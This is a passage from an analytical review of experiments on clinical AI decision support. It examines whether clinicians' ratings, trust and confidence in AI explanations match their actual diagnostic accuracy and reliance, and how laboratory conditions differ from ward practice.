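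After the final stage, participants rated whether the explanations had helped them. Opinion was divided, with few people in the middle. Those who found the explanations more helpful tended to reduce their errors more between the last two stages (the correlation between rating and change in error was −0.74, p = 0.014). Nicolson and colleagues infer that participants could tell whether the explanations were helping or hindering them.

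This comparison isolates the effect of the explanation better than the dosing experiment did. Participants had the program's estimates in both of the last two stages, so the main difference between the stages, apart from any benefit of practice, was the explanation. The ratings were also well spread, which makes a correlation easier to detect.

But the outcome was how much participants' errors fell, which doesn't show whether they relied more on the program. Someone's error can fall because they follow the program more closely, get better at spotting its mistakes, or get better at reading the images themselves. The program's average error was only 9.4 days, so most participants could have improved by deferring to it. One participant's estimates matched the program's 49% of the time without explanations and 98% of the time with them, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. If the people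 who liked the explanations mainly deferred more, the same behaviour would have increased their errors with a less accurate program, and the high ratings would have come from people the explanations harmed.

On average, the explanations had no significant effect on reliance. The weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71 and appropriate reliance from 65.8% to 69.2%, but either change could easily be due to chance. Agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell slightly, from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, similarly cautions that reliance may vary even when people's self-reported confidence stays the same.

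The correlation may also be partly due to chance, because the researchers tested many possible predictors on ten people. If they had run 20 independent tests and no predictor was truly related to benefit, they would still have had about a 25% chance of at least one p-value of 0.014 or lower. The only significant predictors were answers to related questions about the explanations, which is more convincing than several unconnected results would be. However, people who answer one such question favourably are likely to answer the others in the same way.

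None of the information collected before the explanations appeared, including age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit from them. If the result holds up, a hospital could not use a questionnaire to choose in advance which staff should see explanations, but it might be able to let everyone try them and then ask who found them helpful.

### How precise the correlations are

The precision of each of these correlations depends on the number of participants. Fisher's transformation, a standard method for calculating a 95% interval, converts the correlation r to arctanh(r), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of participants, and converts the results back. For the two studies by Nagendran and colleagues, the intervals below assume that the observed correlation was exactly zero. The sign of Nicolson and colleagues' result is reversed so that a positive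 number means higher ratings went with larger improvements.

| Study | People | Answer | Outcome | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues, 2023 | 86 doctors | Usefulness of explanations | Closeness to the AI's dose | None found | −0.21 to 0.21 |
| Nagendran and colleagues, 2024 | 19 physicians | Usefulness of explanations | Looking at explanations | None found | −0.45 to 0.45 |
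| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 clinicians | Helpfulness of explanations | Reduction in error | 0.74 | 0.21 to 0.93 |
| Kopka and colleagues | 146 lay people | Trust in the advice | Switching to the advice | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
| Warren and colleagues | 208 lay people | Trust in the AI | Using its verdicts | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.53 |

The dosing experiment was large enough that a strong correlation between rated usefulness and closeness to the AI's dose is unlikely, though a weak one is possible. The eye-tracking study found no correlation, but its results are compatible with anything from a moderate negative to a moderate positive relationship, so they add little. Nicolson and colleagues studied ten people, so the true correlation could be nearly perfect or too weak to be of practical use.

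The dosing and ultrasound experiments are also compatible. Clinicians may judge reasonably well whether an explanation improved their work, even if their opinion of it has little to do with how closely they follow the program. The tasks and explanations differed as well. The sonographers saw matching images while judging a foetus's age by eye, which they had not been trained to do. The intensive-care doctors saw a list of influential factors that some of the doctors found implausible.

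None of these studies of clinicians reported whether those who gave higher ratings were better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Nicolson and colleagues came closest, since they measured both perceived helpfulness and appropriate reliance, but they reported the correlation between helpfulness and the change in error.

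## Whether ratings pick out the explanation that improves decisions

A developer choosing between explanation designs only needs to know which one improves decisions more. A questionnaire might show this even if it cannot identify which clinicians will follow bad advice. It can also rank the designs in the wrong order, as happened when Buçinca and colleagues asked lay people judging meals which design they trusted more.

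Several recent experiments allow the same comparison among clinicians because they tested more than one design and recorded both opinions and decisions. Some researchers asked clinicians how helpful the AI had been, others how much they trusted it, and others how confident they were in their own diagnoses. Confidence ratings show whether an explanation made clinicians feel surer of their answers, though they are not ratings of the explanation itself.

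### Three formats for written advice

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each from a series of diagnostic puzzles in the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis in their own words. Twenty-four of them had no help. The others saw advice from GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, in one of three formats:

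- a bare diagnosis, with little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis, which listed five possible conditions in order of likelihood with a short justification for each
- step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis

| | Bare diagnosis | Differential list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| AI's own accuracy | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
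| Adherence: diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Adherence: diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Adherence: diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | – |
| Adherence: diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

For the list of possible diagnoses, the figures count only the top one as the AI's advice. Step-by-step reasoning was the only format that made radiologists significantly more accurate than radiologists without AI. Those who saw it were an estimated 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis, or one or two more correct diagnoses in 20. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

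After the last case, the radiologists rated how helpful the AI's support had been. Their ratings were similar for all three formats, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to choose the reasoning format. Spitzer and colleagues infer that the reasoning's benefit had little to do with what the radiologists liked.

The similar ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because each radiologist saw only one format and had nothing to compare it with. A radiologist shown only a diagnosis may find it helpful but still prefer one with reasoning when offered both. The groups were also small. With about 24 people in each, a comparison of two formats would reliably detect only differences in ratings of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is conventionally considered large.

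### Whether the reasoning exposed errors

Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning worked because it let radiologists judge whether the AI was right, and so follow good advice and override bad advice. Their adherence figures support only part of this account. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning went along with the AI 30.4% of the time, and those who saw a bare diagnosis did so 30.6% of the time. The reasoning therefore did not visibly reduce adherence to wrong advice compared with a bare diagnosis, only compared with the differential list, where the figure was 80.0%.

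Most of the advantage over a bare diagnosis came from cases in which the AI was right. With the reasoning, the AI was right in 80% of cases and radiologists agreed with it in at least 90.8% of those, so these cases contributed at least 0.80 × 90.8 = 72.6 points of accuracy. With a bare diagnosis, the same calculation gives at most 0.75 × 90.1 = 67.6 points. These cases therefore account for at least 5 points of the 7.2-point advantage. Part of that gain came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate.

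Radiologists accepted the AI's correct diagnoses slightly more often when its reasoning was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%). If they had been checking the reasoning closely, mistakes in it should have made them more doubtful. Kayser and colleagues, by contrast, found that the correctness of an explanation changed how readily doctors accepted the advice.

The differential list may have done harm by narrowing the radiologists' thinking. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named conditions can look like a complete set, which makes people less likely to think of others. One patient had an eye melanoma that had spread. The AI's reasoning identified an eye melanoma, but its list contained five other conditions and put metastatic carcinoma first. The right diagnosis was missing from the list in four of the 20 cases and was second in another three.

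The evidence about wrong advice comes from few cases. The AI was wrong on five cases when it gave only a diagnosis, seven when it gave a list (counting only the top diagnosis) and four when it gave its reasoning, and these were not all the same cases. The adherence figures are also not compared with the unaided group, so some clinicians who agreed with the AI may have reached the same diagnosis without it.

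Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the effect of differences in the AI's accuracy between formats. When they adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. They also analysed only the cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. The reasoning had no significant advantage in those cases, where participants' accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with a bare diagnosis.

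That second check is too small to be conclusive, because the published percentages imply that only eight cases qualified. Accuracy above 90% also suggests that the AI was right on nearly all of them, so they provide little evidence on whether reasoning helps radiologists catch its errors. The format probably affects decisions, but the experiment does not establish how.

The AI alone was more accurate than any of the groups. Radiologists lost more accuracy by rejecting its correct diagnoses than they gained by correcting its wrong ones, so an explanation could have raised their accuracy just by making them agree with the AI more often.

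### Confidence and accuracy in diagnosing skin disease

The preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on skin disease, with 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people, in which the design that did best on confidence differed from the one that did best on accuracy. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026 under a different title. An account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, reports the same main results as the preprint.

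Each participant saw 12 photographs and one of four kinds of advice. One kind gave only the program's prediction and its confidence level. The others added a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a version of GPT-4. GPT-4 received the program's prediction, right or wrong, and wrote reasons for it.

The physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, with no information about the patient. The program was right on about 9.5 of the 12 photographs. Without AI, the diagnosis physicians listed first was correct only 11.5% of the time. A prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, while a written explanation raised it by 17.7, the smallest gain of the four forms of AI assistance.

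Their confidence rose significantly only with written explanations (by 3.5 points) and heat maps (by 2.8 points). A developer who chose the design that raised confidence most would have picked the written explanations, which improved accuracy least.

Physicians with written explanations gained 8.1 points less in accuracy than those with a bare prediction. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT News article on the published version, also reports that clinicians did best with a prediction alone. But the 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 20.7 points less to 4.4 points more. The experiment therefore does not prove that written explanations helped physicians less than a bare prediction, though it gives no sign that they helped more.

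Confidence was more informative about individual physicians. Among those who saw written explanations, more confident physicians tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the written explanations and so thought harder about them. If the result holds up, confidence could help identify which physicians do well with written explanations, but it would still be a poor guide to whether a hospital should use them.

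Participants also rated four statements about the explanations on a seven-point scale, including whether the explanations had helped them make the final decision and whether they showed how reliable the AI was. These ratings would have allowed a direct test of whether the design participants found most useful was also the best one. But the main results do not include a comparison of the ratings with accuracy, either between designs or between individuals.

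Participants also answered separate questions about how much they trusted the AI. Lay people who reported more trust were slightly more accurate, but this analysis combined answers given with and without AI, so it does not show that they used the AI's advice better.

### What wrong advice did to lay people

The lay participants decided whether a photograph showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They were right 69.7% of the time without help. The program was right on 10 of each person's 12 photographs.

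| Change in lay people's accuracy | Bare prediction | Heat map | Similar images | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| All photographs | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |

Written explanations came out best overall only because the program was usually right. Compared with a bare prediction, they raised lay people's performance by 4.8 percentage points when the program was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. The two effects would balance if the program were right about 58% of the time (0.58 × 4.8 ≈ 0.42 × 6.5). With a less accurate program, lay people would do better without the explanation.

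Participants' confidence rose by nearly the same amount with written explanations (1.9 points) as with a bare prediction (1.8 points), although the two designs differed clearly in how much harm they did when the program was wrong.

Poor explanations also persuaded people. Three dermatologists had graded every explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the program was right but its explanation had low grades, lay people's accuracy rose 11.7 points more with written explanations than with heat maps. In those cases, people were persuaded of the right answer without good reason.

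### A task too hard to show over-reliance

Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians. Expertise may well have helped, but the result is hard to interpret because the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time to begin with. Wrong advice can lower accuracy only when someone would otherwise have given the right answer, so the physicians' accuracy could not have fallen by more than 11.5 points, whereas lay people's fell by 21.

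The 153 physicians received about 380 pieces of wrong advice. If they would have been right on 11.5% of those photographs without the advice, it could have turned only about 44 correct diagnoses into wrong ones, divided among four kinds of explanation. In the remaining cases, following the advice would have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. A physician who changed a guess of eczema to the program's wrong suggestion of Lyme disease, for example, would have relied on bad advice without becoming less accurate.

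The same problem affects another of the study's measures. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they gave right answers only on photographs that the AI had also diagnosed correctly. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance (0.885²) of misdiagnosing two photographs that the AI also got wrong, and would then look deferential. For a lay person who was right 69.7% of the time, the chance would be 9%.

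The measure therefore partly reflects skill. Xu and colleagues found that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8% compared with 72.5% among lay people). They think this suggests that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but the definition of deference would produce some of the difference even if nobody followed the AI.

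A comparison with 320 medical students provides some evidence that experience protects physicians from over-relying on the AI. The students did the same difficult task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This suggests the task could detect some over-reliance, even if it could not measure the full extent of physicians' over-reliance. A fairer test would use photographs that physicians usually diagnose correctly on their own.

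### Seeing the advice first

Half of the participants made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's advice. The other half saw the advice with the photograph, then reconsidered each case with the advice hidden, so everyone made two decisions.

By the second decision, the order did not significantly affect average accuracy in either population. But showing the AI first tended to increase the share of deferential participants. The average increase among lay people was 8.4 points, which was not significant. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, for those who saw written explanations.

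Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in the physicians' resistance to bad advice. The evidence is thin. The 153 physicians were divided among eight groups of about 19, so a difference of 19 points is roughly four people. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about comparing designs in only one order. Written explanations otherwise went with the lowest share of deferential physicians, although that difference was not significant either. A developer might therefore rank the designs differently depending on when the advice appears.

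### Trust and accuracy in breast imaging

In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) recorded the same people's opinions of every design and the decisions they made with it. The 28 participants, mostly radiologists and oncologists, classified breast images as healthy, benign tumour or malignant tumour. They judged ten images without AI and then ten with each of four displays that gave progressively more information. The researchers had trained the AI on ultrasound images, and it was right 81% of the time in testing.

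For each image, participants rated how much they agreed with the AI's suggestion and how much they trusted it. If they disagreed, they gave their own diagnosis. After the sessions they also rated how accurate and how understandable each version of the AI had been. The researchers' statistical model gives these averages:

| Display | Diagnostic accuracy | Trust | Perceived accuracy of AI | Understandability |
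|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 73.6% | 3.03 | 3.04 | 3.18 |
| With probabilities | 74.1% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 2.89 |
| With tumour location added | 66.3% | 3.09 | 3.00 | 3.07 |
| With confidence in the location added | 66.8% | 2.89 | 2.79 | 2.72 |

Adding the tumour's location lowered participants' accuracy by about 7 points compared with showing the diagnosis alone, a statistically significant drop. Yet this display had the highest trust rating, and participants thought the AI was almost as accurate as when it showed only a diagnosis. The differences in trust were not significant, so the ratings did not clearly favour the location display, but they also did not reflect the worse decisions participants made with it.

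Participants found the most detailed display, which harmed their decisions, harder to understand than the diagnosis alone. They also thought the AI less accurate with that display and took longer to decide. But they also thought the AI less accurate when it showed probabilities, which had not harmed their decisions. A developer who rejected designs with low perceived accuracy would have discarded one harmful design and one harmless one, and kept the other harmful design.

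Trust and agreement had a correlation of 0.85, by far the strongest link between stated trust and anything resembling behaviour in these experiments. The figure is less impressive because participants answered both questions about the same suggestion, on the same screen and on similar scales. Someone who thinks a tumour is benign will naturally both agree with and trust an AI that calls it benign. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that matching the clinician's own opinion helps to create trust, in which case trust would result from agreement rather than cause it.

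The analysis also did not report trust separately for right and wrong suggestions, so it cannot show whether trust fell when it should have.

The drop in accuracy may have other causes. Every participant saw the displays in the same order, so those that showed the location always came later, when participants may have been tired. It is also unclear why a marked location would mislead clinicians, though a precise outline may have made a wrong diagnosis look better supported.

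*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a paper from the same university, reports broadly similar results. It also tested 28 health-care professionals on breast cancer diagnosis. When the AI displayed high confidence in its suggestion, they trusted it more, relied on it too much and became less accurate. When it displayed low confidence, they trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer. Stated trust rose and fell with reliance in this study, but higher trust accompanied worse decisions.

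### Annotated brain scans

The best evidence that ratings can favour a helpful design comes from a trial of AI advice on brain scans. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 participants from ten countries to look for bleeding inside the skull in 50 CT scans. Fifty of the participants were radiologists, and the rest were other doctors or medical trainees. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with only the AI's prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan.

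*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports the main figures from the trial, which The Lancet Digital Health published in 2026. The AI was right on 80% of the scans. Participants, particularly those who were not radiologists, rated annotated advice as more useful than plain advice, but the estimated difference was only 0.12 points. Correct annotated advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. Someone who is right 80% of the time without help would be right 88% of the time with such advice.

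The usefulness ratings compare annotated advice with plain advice, while the odds compare annotated advice with no advice. The published odds therefore do not show how much of the improvement came from the annotations, since even a plain prediction would probably have improved accuracy when it was correct. The researchers also found that annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans with bleeding, so the design rated more useful probably also led to better decisions.

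Under-reliance harmed participants' performance more than over-reliance did, and it was associated with uncertainty. An annotation that pointed to a small bleed could both resolve that uncertainty and make the AI seem more useful. It could also help just by persuading participants to follow the AI, since each of them saw 40 correct suggestions and only ten wrong ones.

The results for melanoma follow the same pattern, but they come from two papers. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists reported more trust in the AI and more confidence in their diagnoses when it gave explanations based on dermatological knowledge than when it gave only a prediction. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* then measured the decisions of 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages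 of melanomas and harmless moles they classified correctly, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations.

Individual results varied widely around that average. With explanations, 34 dermatologists performed better, 22 performed the same and 20 performed worse. Some of this variation is chance, because anyone's score will differ from one set of images to another. But a hospital that chose the explanations because they were better on average could not assume that every dermatologist would benefit.

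### Where opinions and decisions agreed

In the two cases where researchers compared plain advice with one kind of explanation, clinicians preferred the explanation or trusted it more, and it improved their decisions. Clinicians' opinions were less useful for predicting which explanation would improve decisions in experiments that compared several designs, the choice developers face more often. With so few experiments, this difference may be a coincidence.

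Another possible reason is that ratings mostly reflect how convincing an explanation is. Convincing explanations improve decisions when the AI is usually right and clinicians reject too much of its advice, as in the brain-scan trial. They do harm when clinicians already accept too much wrong advice. But the skin disease experiment does not fit this account well. The physicians were far less accurate than the program, so being convinced should have helped them, yet the written explanations raised their confidence most and their accuracy least.

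The experiments compare as follows:

| Study | What opinions favoured | What decisions favoured | Did they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | No clear favourite (helpfulness) | Step-by-step reasoning | No |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | Written explanations and heat maps (confidence) | Bare prediction, not significant | No, but the evidence is weak |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | Written explanations and bare prediction about equally (confidence) | Written explanations when the AI was right, bare prediction when it was wrong | Partly |
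| Rezaeian and colleagues | Tumour location, not significant (trust) | Diagnosis only, or with probabilities | No |
| Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues | Annotated scans (usefulness) | Annotated scans | Probably |
| The two melanoma papers | Explanations (trust and confidence) | Explanations | Yes, but in separate papers |

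## Features of clinical work that laboratory tests leave out

In most experiments so far, a clinician looked at a prepared case, saw AI advice and gave an answer, with no other patients waiting. A doctor on a ward can also examine the patient, order a test, ask a colleague or choose not to open the AI program, and may use the same program for months. Each of these differences could change how much the doctor relies on the advice. Researchers have measured some of these effects, but others are only plausible.

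| Feature of clinical work | How it could change reliance | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Examination and further tests | Clinicians can check doubtful advice or put off the decision | Plausible |
| Rarer wrong advice | An explanation has fewer errors to expose | Follows from arithmetic if behaviour stays the same |
| Hours on shift | Clinicians stop opening the program | Measured in one emergency department |
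| Time that explanations take | Clinicians skip them or choose a quicker display | Extra time measured, effect on reliance plausible |
| Colleagues | They catch errors or add pressure to accept them | Measured in a simulation, plausible on wards |
| Accountability and patients' wishes | Clinicians choose what they can defend or what the patient will accept | Plausible |
| Outcomes of earlier cases | Clinicians learn when the program is wrong | Measured within one sitting, plausible over months |

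### Examination and further tests

In a vignette study, a clinician who doubts an AI's suggestion of pneumonia can usually only accept or reject it. At the bedside, the same clinician could listen to the patient's chest, ask when the cough began or order a blood test. Any of these might reveal that the suggestion is wrong, whatever explanation came with it, so vignette studies may overstate how often clinicians accept wrong AI advice.

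Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) came closer to bedside conditions in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They report how all 38 physicians behaved in the drug-dosing simulation from which Nagendran and colleagues took their eye-tracking data. The physicians could examine a mannequin and question an experimenter playing the nurse. They chose doses before and after seeing the AI's recommendation, and said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

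Each physician treated six patients, two of whom received unsafe recommendations. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The researchers invented all the recommendations. According to Nagendran and colleagues, doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

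| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop the AI | 29% | 83% |
| Would stop the AI or asked for a second opinion | – | 92% |
| Average shift in fluid dose (ml per hour) | 80 | 40 |
| Average shift in blood-pressure drug (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Physicians changed at least one dose in 46% of the 228 trials. The published results do not give this figure separately for safe and unsafe advice.

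Physicians in the simulation over-relied on 17% of the unsafe advice, as measured by the stopping question, while participants in Choudhury and colleagues' written cases accepted half of the wrong advice. These rates are hard to compare because the simulation's unsafe doses were extreme, most participants in the written-case experiment were nurses, and stopping an automatic infusion differs from rejecting a diagnosis. The simulation also had no comparison group who saw the same patients on paper, so it cannot show how much the realistic setting reduced over-reliance.

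The stopping question may also understate the influence of the advice. Physicians stopped unsafe advice almost three times as often as safe advice, yet the weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two. Some physicians may have stopped the AI's dose but still moved their own dose towards it.

Physicians did not appear to check suspicious advice against the information available in the room. They looked no more at the patient, the monitor, the chart or the AI's explanations after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. They had already examined the patient, so they may have seen no need to look again.

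Information from an AI can prompt clinicians to look again at a patient's record. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked 25 trainee critical-care specialists to think aloud while planning treatment for four patients with sepsis. For one patient, a display of unusual features flagged a history of heart valve disease, although the latest heart scan showed none. Four of the five doctors who saw the display spent extra time looking for other signs of how well the heart was working, though thinking aloud may have encouraged this.

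Neither experiment let clinicians order a test and wait for the result. Sivaraman and colleagues found that intensive-care clinicians on real wards often handled uncertainty by giving a small amount of treatment and watching what happened. One clinician said that "response to treatment is diagnostic information." A doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis might similarly order a scan or see the patient again the next day. A yes-or-no count of adherence can't record this response, because the doctor has neither accepted nor rejected the advice. Responding this way could plausibly protect patients from wrong advice, but neither experiment tested that.

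Clinicians also learn things from patients that may be missing from a program's data. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV clinicians in South Carolina a mock-up of a program that predicts whether treatment will stop controlling the virus. The clinicians said they would also consider whether a patient had a home, insurance and a supportive family. One asked how old the program's information about drug use was. If a patient lost their home last week, a doctor might sensibly override a low risk score that the patient's record seems to support, but a vignette study that supplies only the record cannot reproduce that decision.

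Evidence from real consultations is mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, tested for signs that physicians had adopted a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not reliably tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, and the two sets did not differ significantly in diagnosis, test orders or treatment plans. This is evidence against widespread copying, but it does not show whether physicians noticed the chatbot's errors.

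Results from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya are less reassuring. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 patient visits in which clinicians used a language model built into the record system. The model made harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared in the clinicians' final notes, even though the clinicians had real patients to question and examine. However, the figures do not show what the clinicians would have written without the model, or whether patients received the recommended care. In 118 visits, a risk present in the clinician's first notes was completely gone by the final version.

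### How often the advice is wrong

Researchers need enough wrong advice to measure over-reliance, so they often make 15% to 25% of it wrong. The simulated AI in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* misclassified 10 of 60 tissue samples, or 17%. Buçinca and colleagues' AI was wrong for a quarter of the meals. The share was higher in other experiments, at a third of the recommendations in Festor and colleagues' simulation and just over half in Choudhury and colleagues' written cases.

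Clinicians may see far fewer AI errors at work than in an experiment. The Kenyan model gave harmful advice in 7.8% of visits. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes an emergency department trial in which experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate. These figures are not directly comparable with laboratory error rates, since advice can be wrong without being harmful, and some diagnostic programs are less accurate.

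An explanation that helps in an experiment can then do harm in practice. Suppose it makes clinicians 20 percentage points more likely to reject wrong advice and 3 points less likely to accept right advice. If the diagnosis is a yes-or-no question and w is the share of advice that is wrong, the change in accuracy is:

change in accuracy = 20 × w − 3 × (1 − w)

| Share of advice that is wrong | Gain from rejecting wrong advice | Loss from rejecting right advice | Net change in accuracy |
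|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +5.00 points | −2.25 points | +2.75 points |
| 17% | +3.33 points | −2.50 points | +0.83 points |
| 7.8% | +1.56 points | −2.77 points | −1.21 points |
| 5% | +1.00 point | −2.85 points | −1.85 points |

The explanation's gain and loss cancel out when 13% of the advice is wrong (3/23). The explanation would therefore increase the number of correct diagnoses in an experiment with 25% wrong advice, but reduce it in a hospital whose program is wrong 5% of the time.

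Accuracy gives every error the same weight, which may be unreasonable. When 5% of the AI's advice is wrong, the explanation prevents 1 case of over-reliance per 100 patients and causes 2.85 of under-reliance. The hospital might still prefer to have the explanation if following wrong advice means missing a cancer and rejecting correct advice means an unnecessary scan.

Some explanations have the opposite pattern. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 medical students working with an AI that was wrong in 27% of cases. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong, for an average benefit of about 3.3 points. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and the students behaved the same way, the average benefit would rise to about 5.7 points. The experiment would then understate the average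 benefit, although the explanations would still make each AI error harder to catch.

Khanna and colleagues attribute the pattern to the explanations being equally persuasive whether the advice was right or wrong. When the AI gave explanations, the students treated it as about 15 points more accurate than it was.

Both calculations assume that clinicians respond to a wrong suggestion the same way no matter how rare wrong suggestions are. A radiologist who sees several errors an hour has reason to keep checking the heat maps, but may stop if errors appear only every few weeks. The 20-point advantage in the example could then shrink as the program improves. This is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that varied the share of wrong advice while keeping the cases otherwise similar.

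### Time on shift and optional use

Participants in a laboratory usually see every piece of advice, but clinicians can often choose whether to open a program. Yesil describes an emergency department trial, published in Nature Medicine, that covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had SHAKED, a decision-support program built on several language models. Clinicians' use of the program fell from 68% to 30% over the trial's four weeks.

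Use also fell over the course of a shift. The odds that a physician would open the program dropped by 28% with each additional hour (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a physician with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a chance of about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil blames fatigue, but hours on shift measure it only indirectly, because queues, handovers and the mix of patients can also change during a shift. The decline over the four weeks may have had a different cause, such as the novelty wearing off.

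Low use weakens any effect found in an experiment. If an explanation raises accuracy by 5 points among doctors who see it, and they open the program for 30% of patients, the gain across all patients is about 1.5 points. The gain would be larger if doctors opened the program mainly for patients it could help. The trial showed some sign of selective use, since the odds of opening the program were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Low use also limits the harm from wrong advice, because doctors see less of it.

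Even after opening a program, a clinician may skip its explanation. One participant in Wu and colleagues' study said they might click on the explanation if the program's risk level differed from their own impression of the patient, but probably would not if the two matched. The researchers concluded that clinicians want explanations mainly when they disagree with the AI. The evidence is limited to interviews about a mock-up, and only this participant directly described the behavior.

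If clinicians open explanations only when they disagree with the program, they save time but leave some errors unchecked. In the earlier example of a doctor and a program that are each right 80% of the time, both give the same wrong answer in 4 of 100 cases. The doctor would never see the explanations for those 4, even if the heat maps coloured the collarbones. In most experiments the explanation appears every time, so participants have a chance to notice the error.

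German trainees in general practice described another kind of selective use in interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. They typically formed their own opinion first and consulted a language model when a case was ambiguous. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one said. If doctors use AI this way, the advice they see mostly concerns ambiguous cases, on which the AI may also be less accurate. Its average error rate across all cases would then understate how often the advice they read is wrong.

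Explanations also take time to read. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, measured this with eight professional sleep scorers. The scorers marked arousals, the brief sleep disturbances that doctors count when diagnosing conditions such as sleep apnoea. They saw AI suggestions either from the start or as a check after marking the recording themselves, with or without explanations and confidence scores.

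Scorers in the sleep experiment took longer when the AI explained its suggestions and when they used it to check their work afterwards. Most preferred to have suggestions from the start, which was faster. But when they used the AI as a later check, they performed about 30% better with explanations than without. A busy sleep laboratory might therefore choose a faster arrangement than the one that produced the best results in the experiment.

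The 30% figure needs some caution because Kraft and colleagues used a different patient's recording for each arrangement, so part of the difference may come from the recordings. They also judged performance against the clinical scoring they had used to train the AI. The later checks did not improve overall performance when measured against a consensus of human scorers. The eight scorers found an average of about 64 of 76 arousals after the check, up from 51, but their false alarms rose from about 56 to 90. The scorers readily added the AI's suggestions and rarely removed their own marks.

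When suggestions without explanations were available from the start, one scorer saved time by checking only the places the AI had marked. This strategy causes errors of omission, because the scorer misses any arousal the AI missed. The scorer worked this way while a moderator watched by screen-sharing. More people might do so with a queue of recordings and nobody watching, but the experiment did not test that.

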